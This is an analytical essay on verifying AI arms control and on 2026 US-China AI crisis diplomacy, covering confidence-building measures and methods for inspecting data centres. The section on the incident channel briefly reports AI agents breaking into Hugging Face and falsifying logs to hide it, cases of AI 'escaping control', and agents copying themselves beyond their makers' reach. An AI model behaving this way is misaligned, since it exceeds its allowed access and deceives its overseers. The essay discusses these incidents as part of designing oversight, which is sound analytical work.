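Vaynman and Volpe treat AI as a single technology, but *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines it in stages, from training to use. Hickey, then at OpenAI, asked what an outsider could learn at each stage about the purpose of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

An AI system's inputs reveal little about whether its purpose is military or civilian. Hickey rates this distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data and low to medium for compute. Fine-tuning data is more informative. Developers often fine-tune a model after its main training, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. A collection of satellite pictures for tracking missile launchers would make the purpose fairly obvious. But fine-tuning also lets a government convert a civilian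 model for military use at little cost.

As models become more general, their abilities also reveal less about their owners' intentions. Hickey compares them with Aegis, an American missile defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan based on Aegis because it would do little against Russian missiles. The system's narrow abilities made it easier to believe that the United States was worried about Iran. Software that could learn to handle many kinds of missile would not offer that reassurance.

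Hardware is the easiest part of an AI weapon to recognise, since a missile, for example, has a limited range and is expensive to convert to another purpose. Hickey therefore thinks governments would do better to limit weapons that use AI than the models themselves. But an inspector could hardly confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner can easily change the software.

Hickey also suggests measuring the overlap by the ratio *y*/*x*, where an *x* per cent improvement in civilian models raises military capability by *y* per cent. A ratio close to 1 means that civilian progress is almost the same as military progress. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio low because armed forces had made little use of foundation models. It has probably risen a good deal since, given the Pentagon's push to adopt commercial models quickly.

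How threatening a dual-use technology seems also depends on which country has it. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) notes that Taiwan's lead in chip manufacturing troubles Washington far less than China's progress does. Kot argues that outsiders look not only at a country's technology but also at how much control its government has over private firms and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. When both are strong, a foreign government will suspect that any civilian technology could end up with the military.

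Kot tests the argument on American export controls. In the 1990s the United States tried to separate Chinese civilian buyers from military ones. Rules from 1996 let civilian buyers import, without a licence, computers 3.5 times as powerful as those military buyers could. As China promoted military-civil fusion, American officials lost confidence in the distinction. The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entries that Kot classed as supporting China's military rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022 the United States abandoned the distinction for advanced chips and the machines that make them, and required licences for sales to any buyer in China.

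Hostility could explain much of this without Kot's theory. A government that already fears China may both tighten its controls and stop believing that buyers are civilian. Kot concedes that a study of one country cannot separate these causes, and that the study leaves out how Beijing sees the United States. Chinese officials could easily apply the same test to American AI companies whose Pentagon contracts allow "any lawful use". If ownership matters as much as Kot thinks, a rival would still worry that the government might take over a data centre in a crisis, even if inspectors confirmed that it belonged to a private company doing civilian work.

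### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states face a transparency-security trade-off, because inspection strong enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that weaken the host. The usual explanation for the scarcity of arms control, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because it doesn't explain why states seldom remove that fear by giving inspectors unrestricted access.

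Their model has a host, which might secretly arm, and an inspector, which might respond with an arms race or a war. In each period, arming costs the host *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it doesn't succeed, the inspector still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. The host will not arm in secret if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is the value an agreement creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict. *G* is what the host would gain from a new weapon, compared with what it would get as punishment for cheating. *δ*, a number below 1, discounts future benefits. The left side is the reward the host can expect to lose by cheating, either because the inspector catches it or because the finished weapon reveals the cheating. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Better detection increases the left side, so every agreement needs some minimum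 value of *τ*.

There is also a maximum amount of inspection that an agreement can allow, because inspectors may learn things that would help their own government win a war or an arms race. If they learn enough, that government would rather use the advantage than keep the agreement, and the host, expecting this, won't let the inspectors in. A deal is possible only if the maximum is at least as high as the minimum. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave away no secrets, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

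A simpler example, with invented figures, shows how this works. Suppose that having no agreement is worth 0 to each side and mutual restraint is worth 10. A state that cheats gets 30 if it escapes detection and −20 if inspectors catch it. When the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average

30(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 30 − 50*p*

Compliance pays when 10 is at least as much as 30 − 50*p*, which means that *p* must be at least 0.4.

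If inspection this strong exposes secrets and the host loses 16 as a result, whether it cheats or not, restraint is worth 10 − 16 = −6. The host would be better off without an agreement, so it refuses. Lighter inspection doesn't help. If the loss is proportional to the chance of detection, the host can accept a chance of at most 0.25, where the loss reaches 10 and cancels the benefit of restraint, but at that level the host still does better by cheating.

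Suppose next that engineers invent a device that reports violations and hides most other information, so that the harm to the host from the same inspection falls to 4. Restraint is now worth 6, and a deal is possible, even though neither side trusts the other any more and cheating is just as tempting. The case for combining technical work with diplomacy depends largely on the possibility that a better device will allow an agreement that no amount of negotiation could have achieved with the old one.

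The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later decided that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. In the second round, they proposed to monitor a single missile plant, using a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. (Engineers are now trying to develop similar monitoring for data centres.) The sensor helped the treaty succeed, but so did Soviet leaders' conclusion that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

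Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships without requiring inspections, since any spy could see one under construction, but they failed to limit armies or aircraft. France wanted inspections. Britain opposed them because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it feared that France would then stop believing its promise to help against Germany.

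Coe and Vaynman's third case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security, which had also been responsible for hiding the weapons. He had reason to be afraid, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

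According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Vaynman's two papers also explain the success of the 1972 missile agreements differently. She and Coe attribute it to better satellites. She and Volpe attribute it to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets, and say that satellites had little to do with it. If better observation made the agreements possible, better monitoring devices might do the same for AI. But if the agreements depended on missiles looking different from space rockets, such devices may achieve little as long as armies and companies run the same models on the same chips.

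### What the model leaves out

Detection deters cheating only if the inspecting government acts on the violations it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In the invented example, if the inspecting government acted on only half of the cheating it found, the chance of detection would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.8 to have the same effect. Even with the protective device, the host's cost would double to 8, leaving it a benefit of 2. If the government acted on less than 40% of the cheating it found, even perfect detection would not be enough.

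The model also assumes that both sides would gain from restraint. Trachtenberg (2025) disputes this in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to overturn the existing order. Coe and Vaynman also assume opposed interests, but show that a deal can still spare both sides the cost of an arms race. However, a government may expect to win the race, or may value its weapons for other reasons. If restraint were worth 3 to one side instead of 10, even a device that exposed secrets worth only 4 would make the deal a net loss for that side. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, therefore asks why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal.

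In the model, both sides know how much an inspection would harm the host. But in Iraq, American officials largely failed to see how much the inspections threatened Saddam's hold on power, so they misread his refusals. The same could happen with AI. If a government kept inspectors out of a data centre, the other side would have to guess whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or protecting its best company's designs.

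Coe and Vaynman also assume that inspectors never mistake innocent activity for cheating. They say a few false alarms would not change their results, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more frequent. This may be a serious problem for AI, because permitted and forbidden work can use the same chips in similar ways.

A footnote in their paper raises the possibility, not covered by the model, that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban without telling army lorries from farmers' lorries, but the cost to the civilian economy might have been too high. A ceiling on everyone's compute would work similarly, because inspectors would need to know how much computing took place but not whether it was military. It would also have a similar economic cost.

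## Confidence-building measures for military AI

Governments that won't accept inspectors or a limit on everyone's compute can still agree to warn each other before doing something that might cause alarm, and to answer each other's calls afterwards. These confidence-building measures only reduce the danger that one side will mistake an accident, a test or an exercise for the start of an attack. They expose fewer secrets than an inspection because each side chooses what to disclose, but this also allows a government planning an attack to lie.

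### What worked between Washington and Moscow

The hotline of June 1963 carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave each side time to translate and think before replying. Operators tested the line every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and a US carrier in the Mediterranean sent aircraft towards it. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but could not tell why they had been sent. President Johnson used the hotline to explain that they were going to investigate, and Moscow could check this by watching where they flew.

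*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, discusses the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972. US and Soviet warships and aircraft had been shadowing and harassing each other, and had sometimes collided. The agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres, barred crews from practising attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and gave the navies ways to signal the presence of submarines. It did not require either navy to give up ships or waters. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, mostly in private, so neither side had to posture for the public.

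The agreement did not settle what the law of the sea allowed. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where Moscow said the warships had no right of passage.

In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. They send the planned date, launch area and expected impact area through their permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Giving notice reveals almost nothing secret, because the other side's satellites and radars would detect the launch anyway.

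A launch notice is useless, however, if it doesn't reach the people monitoring the radar. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after telling Russia about it, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea. The 1988 agreement did not cover Norway, but a notice sent under it could also have failed to reach the radar crews.

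The hotline message of 1967, the rules for ships and the launch notices all explained things the other side could already see, and it could check those explanations against what happened next. But much of what could go wrong with AI would happen inside software, where the other side may see only the damage.

### The calls that China did not take

The United States and China have copied many of these measures. They signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998, agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, and set up direct lines between their presidents and later their defence ministries. But as Horowitz and Scharre note, dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft have continued.

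The lines have also failed when the United States most wanted them. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. For hours after the collision, the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take a call. In August 2022, China cancelled the maritime safety talks and other military contacts because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister. China refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

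One reason for the difference from the Cold War is that the rules benefit the two sides unequally. American and Soviet ships followed each other around the world, and either navy could lose men in a collision. Today, American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones patrol near America's. China objects to the patrols themselves, and rules that make them safer also make them easier to continue. China may even benefit from some risk of an accident if it makes the Americans more cautious.

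Beijing also stays silent to show displeasure. A government that treats contact as a reward for good behaviour will withdraw it in a crisis, when both sides need it, and a better telephone line will not prevent that. Nor will a better line help if the Chinese officer who answers has nothing to say until the Communist Party's leaders have agreed on a position.

Even a measure that fails to prevent a clash can limit the damage. Horowitz and Scharre cite the border between China and India, where earlier agreements did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but soldiers on both sides mostly followed a rule against using firearms, which probably reduced deaths. Horowitz and Scharre also note that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, argued in February 2020 for American-Chinese measures on military AI, with the 1972 naval agreement as a model.

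The military channels are open again. In September 2024 China gave the United States some advance notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that officers met under the 1998 agreement in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported after September's summit that the two governments also plan to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. All these meetings took place while relations were fairly warm, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would do after another collision or a quarrel over Taiwan.

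### Proposals for AI

Horowitz and Scharre's paper contains most of the current ideas for confidence-building measures for military AI, which they offer for study without endorsing any. They argue that a naval officer understands an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous vessel follows its programming even in situations the programmers did not foresee. If the vessel fires, the other side can't tell whether the government that deployed it intended the attack.

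Under rules of behaviour for autonomous craft, each side would state how its uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces, and might give notice before sending them into disputed areas. Outsiders could see whether a craft kept its distance without access to its code. Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities is therefore easier to follow here than in most areas of AI.

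Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second" rule, under which an autonomous craft fires only if someone fires at it first. If every country adopted the rule and every sensor worked, no autonomous craft would fire first. But if a craft misidentified a flare as a missile, it would fire at a side that hadn't attacked, and that side's craft, following the same rule, would fire back.

Disclosing the rules lets a rival learn how the craft will react and exploit this. A rival can easily herd a ship that always turns away at a known distance or steal one that never shoots first, as China showed in 2016 when its sailors picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days. Countries may also abandon the rules in war if breaking them brings a large advantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to stop merchant vessels and see to the safety of their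 crews before sinking them. Submarines could do this only by surfacing, which left them exposed, and their commanders soon stopped obeying the law.

A related proposal would bar autonomous craft from certain areas. It would do the most good in disputed waters, but governments fear that staying out of those waters would look like giving up their claims.

In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler ask what should happen when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's, or when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. They want the U.S. and Chinese militaries to discuss such cases until each can tell the other's accidents from its intended actions. Agreed standards could come later.

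*Marking uncrewed systems.* An uncrewed craft could show how autonomous it is through paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. Markings are easier to fake than missiles, however, because anyone can paint a stripe on a hull or switch on a transmitter. An enemy could also use the markings to identify which vessels it could sink without killing anyone.

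Markings used honestly can also mislead. Many craft switch between remote control and autonomy during a voyage. Operators have had accidents because they misunderstood their own equipment, and a foreign captain would know much less about it. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be at least as dangerous as no signal. Of all the proposals, marking seems to offer the least benefit relative to its drawbacks, except perhaps for a simple sign that nobody is on board.

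Armed forces could tell each other how they test an AI system before fielding it, while keeping the results and the system's abilities secret. The United States does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons: it urges other countries to carry them out but does not publish its own. Sharing test methods is meant to stop competitors from cutting tests short because each fears that the other will deploy first.

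If the exchange improved testing, it would also give the rival more reliable weapons. A government therefore has to decide whether it fears the other side's accidents or its competence more. Accidents are probably the greater danger near nuclear forces or in a crowded strait in peacetime, while competence would be the greater danger in a long war. The exchange could also prove meaningless, since an American promise of thorough testing would be hard to believe if the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models left no time for it.

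Cooperation on civilian safety research is a milder measure, which Horowitz and Scharre compare to the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight. Both are open to the objection that the rival may learn something useful to its armed forces.

Countries can agree on a shared vocabulary while conceding almost nothing. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and have published a glossary of terms for it. Horowitz and Scharre blame the weakness of international rules on cyber conduct partly on a lack of agreed definitions, though also on countries that wanted to avoid limits. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, makes definitions the first task for the official US-China talks, including which situations count as a "major risk" and which kinds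 of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.

The talks could stall over definitions, which officials can argue about for years. Officials could also agree on a word but apply it differently. This has already happened with the name of the technology. The White House announced in September that both leaders would use "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's account of the summit said "artificial intelligence". That difference does no harm, but a similar disagreement over the meaning of "incident" could lead one side to expect a warning that the other didn't think it had to give.

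In joint crisis exercises, officials from both countries would work through an invented emergency, such as a night-time collision between a drone ship and a frigate. They would find out whom to call, how long an answer takes and which facts the other side asks for first. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, argues for a habit of talking before it is needed, and exercises are one way to form that habit.

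A realistic joint exercise reveals who really makes decisions and at what point a government would use force. Participants would therefore have good reason to misrepresent their own procedures, and the other side might rely on what it saw. Using fictional countries and retired officials would reduce this risk, but serving staff would learn less. Even a monthly test call between the two sides would show whether anyone answers.

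Stokes and Remler expect critics to object that talks encourage Washington to give way to Beijing, and that an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China because China has a poor record of keeping such promises, including one on cybersecurity in 2015. They reply that diplomacy can carry firm warnings, and that the measures they propose would not limit American capabilities. This is a good answer to the fear of being weakened, but it does little to address the concern that Beijing would sign the agreement and then not answer Washington's calls.

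### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American side had high hopes when official talks began. Xi and Biden discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The public accounts of the meeting were more polite, but in its own account Beijing also complained about American restrictions.

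Biden and Xi still made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons that November. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, according to Stokes and Remler, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed.

American policy changed in spring 2026, after the AI developer Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that officials regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon because it could break into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that both governments were alarmed, and that officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said then that the channel's form was undecided. The two governments agreed on a channel only after another four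 months and another summit.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans had kept chip controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was apparently not counting the two governments' earlier AI talks in Geneva.

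Each government issued its own text on the Washington summit. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the American text announces a Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry's text, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, is nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

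Neither text sets any limits. CBS News reported that Trump said of America's lead, "I'm not looking to open it up," and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allowed, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Beijing doesn't want talks with Washington to replace wider ones. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who welcomed the bilateral talks but called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI.

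In early November Bessent said he expected the next exchange to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but no details followed on what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

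It is unclear whether the promised exchange between officials took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on that date, and no result was public in early December. The Korea Times had taken the American promise to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange happened on 19 November and produced two general statements. But five days later, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November, which suggests that China had a different exchange in mind.

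### How the incident channel would have to work

Both governments have formally accepted the incident channel, but they still have to design nearly all of it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described the main steps to VOA.

Before governments can notify each other of serious AI incidents, they have to learn of them from the private companies that run most of the advanced systems. Each country would therefore have to require its large AI companies to report such incidents. Companies may hesitate because a report can bring fines and drive away customers. They also may not know what happened. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If agents did the same in a Chinese network, the US government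 could send an inaccurate notice in good faith.

A duty on companies would not cover mistakes made by the armed forces themselves. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, relays a CNN report of one such mistake in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran, but inspectors found none on board.

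Huxiu suggests that this near miss led to the channel, because CNN published its report two days before Bessent's proposal. The timing is weak evidence, because officials had been discussing a channel since at least May. The channel would hardly have helped anyway, since the Americans didn't know they were making a mistake and the Chinese didn't know that anyone was about to board their ship. Asking Beijing about the cargo might have helped, but only if the Americans had believed the answer.

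The two sides would also need to agree on what requires notice. In 1975 the countries of Europe and North America agreed at Helsinki to announce military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. There is no similar number for AI. Triolo suggests that notice might be required when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That could produce a great many notices. Huxiu cites a British research group that recorded 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026 alone, about ten a day, and officials who received that many alerts would soon stop reading them carefully. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would produce far fewer notices, but many would arrive after the damage had occurred.

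According to Huxiu, the United States and China had not settled by late September who would decide whether an event counts as a serious threat, and China did not want Washington to define the term by itself.

The purpose of a notice is to persuade the other side that it is not under attack. How far it can do so depends on how often an attacker would send the same message. Suppose a hospital network fails and the victim's government puts the chance of a deliberate attack at *p*. A country responsible for an accident admits it with probability *r*, and an attacker falsely claims an accident with probability *q*. After receiving a notice, the victim should put the chance of an attack at

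*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*]

In an invented example, the estimated chance of an attack is 20% before any notice, attackers give a false notice 10% of the time, and others give a truthful one 90% of the time. Receiving a notice then lowers the estimate to about 3%. If attackers also gave notice 90% of the time, the estimate would stay at 20%.

With the first set of values, a victim that hears nothing should raise its estimate that the incident was deliberate to about 69%, because a country that had caused an accident would probably have said so. Silence is therefore more dangerous when the channel is trusted. If Beijing refused a call to show displeasure, as it did in 2023, Washington might take the refusal as a sign of guilt. If both sides already expect silence, with *r* at only 0.3, hearing nothing raises the estimate only to about 24%, but the channel is then of little use in most accidents.

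The notifying side can make its claim more believable by offering something an attacker would not. Stopping the agent is probably the best proof, because the victim can see the intrusion end, much as Moscow could watch where the American aircraft flew in 1967. But some agents may be hard to stop, especially if they have copied themselves to computers their makers don't control.

Triolo expects dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies, to send and receive the notices. They would need to be able to interpret logs and have the authority to contact a minister at any hour. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should learn quickly of anything that affects nuclear command systems.

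The present arrangement is poorly suited to military incidents. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handle trade, lead the AI dialogue, while the two defence ministries run the crisis and maritime talks. If an autonomous warship rammed a Chinese frigate because of a software fault, the AI specialists and the admirals would be on separate lines. The two governments could put a liaison officer in each office or agree in advance which line to use for which incidents.

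Protecting the information may be the hardest part. To explain how an agent broke in, the sender may have to describe an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, which the receiver's intelligence services could use elsewhere. The description would also show what the sender's best models can do. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are bad, but that its survival will depend on how well each side protects what the other tells it. In an emergency, a first notice would need to include only the time, the systems affected and a way to block the agent, and engineers could discuss the rest later.

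Yuyuan Tantian wants the agreement to set deadlines for notices and consequences for failing to send them. Consequences are harder to set than deadlines because the victim would have to show that the other government knew about the incident and chose not to report it, and the proof would usually be in that government's files.

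## Checking what declared data centres are used for

A government that breaks a rule usually holds the evidence, whether the rule covers AI incidents or data centres. If the United States and China agreed to limit what their largest data centres compute, each would want proof from inside the other's buildings. But the models, code and customers' data there are among the most valuable secrets either country has, so an inspector would have to learn what the chips were doing without seeing any of that material.

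Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) used earlier research and 18 interviews with experts to work out how inspectors could check what declared data centres are used for. Their working paper for the American research institute RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, covers only computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. This includes training leading models and running services with very many users, but excludes small clusters and home computers.

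### Four claims to check

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above a certain size, and a company declares that its data centre spent June answering customers' questions with an existing model. An inspector would need to check that the company did answer those questions with that model, that the model and its answers comply with the agreement, that the chips did nothing else in June, and that the company has no undeclared data centre where it could have done the forbidden training. The last check mostly involves tracking chips and finding buildings.

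A host that wants to cheat will lie about the claim that inspectors check least well. If inspectors would catch a lie about any one of three claims 90% of the time, but a lie about the fourth only 20% of the time, they have about a 20% chance of catching a careful cheat. An excellent instrument for checking one claim therefore adds little if another goes unchecked.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that could in principle check all four claims by itself, so inspectors who use several layers have a backup if one fails.

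| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Security functions inside AI chips record and sign what the chips run | Basic versions exist, but attackers have often broken them |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables fingerprint the data that passes | Detailed designs, no complete device |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments measure the chips from outside, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared work | Experiments on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
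| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| Intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

### Evidence from chips and from people

Chip features would give the fullest view of what a data centre is used for. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets only approved system software start. Some also have confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to the other party. With stronger versions of these features, a chip could sign a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. An agreed program could then test the model and report only whether it passed. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI developer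 Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

But the inspector would have to rely on a chip that the host owns and that the host's industry may have designed. Intel reported 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing even four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

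*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable now to speculative. Physical inspection and checks of cloud companies' billing records are deployable now. A meter inside the chip that counts its operations still needs basic development. In one design, about 10,000 tiny security blocks spread across the chip would each stop it working when a licence ran out. They would take up less than 1% of the chip, but no single protective case would enclose them. Another design puts one guard processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters in today's chips, but these were designed for finding faults, and the host's software can access them.

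Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If the firms started today, enough chips would have the features sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore the least ready. Delay would also make the plan harder to carry out, because it depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects production to become less concentrated.

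A lower standard of security might shorten the wait. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses equipment that reveals tampering. Ansari argues that AI chips should meet the same standard. A host could still open a chip, but inspectors would find out at their next visit.

Methods that rely on people need no new hardware. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in private, show them parts of the company's declaration and ask whether they were true. Many people would know the answer. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. But a company could give the forbidden work to a small, carefully chosen group, and Baker and colleagues expect this to become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

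An engineer who confided in a foreign inspector would also normally risk an espionage charge, so both governments would have to protect such reports by law. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the host's permission, but a government that bases an accusation on secret intelligence can seldom show outsiders the proof.

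### One record's path through a network tap

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting network taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The inspector would receive fingerprints of the traffic but not the traffic itself.

For example, one record consists of a customer's question and the model's answer. The question arrives encrypted, and a gateway in the building decrypts it before it passes through the tap on its way to the AI chips. The answer also passes through the tap on its way out.

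Data on a network travels in packets, whose headers contain addresses, serial numbers and padding. Some of these values are arbitrary, so they could carry a secret message. The tap overwrites these arbitrary values and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry one either.

The tap also computes a hash of the contents, which is a short string of digits that a standard formula produces from data of any length. Changing one letter of the answer produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find another answer with the same hash. The hash goes to the inspector along a separate optical fibre, and both sides note the time. The host stores the original question and answer.

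Weeks later, the inspector picks that hash at random and asks for the record behind it. The host can't substitute a more innocent record, because its hash would not match. The record goes to a separate secure facility, where computers hash it again, run the declared model on the same question and compare the new answer with the recorded one. The computers could also test whether the model complies with the agreement. The inspector learns the result but never sees the record.

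The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover what happens inside this facility, but Baker and colleagues describe how such a facility could work. The inspector would supply, operate and guard the computers to prevent the host from tampering with the tests. The host would supervise the work and control everything leaving the building, so that the inspector could take away only the agreed result.

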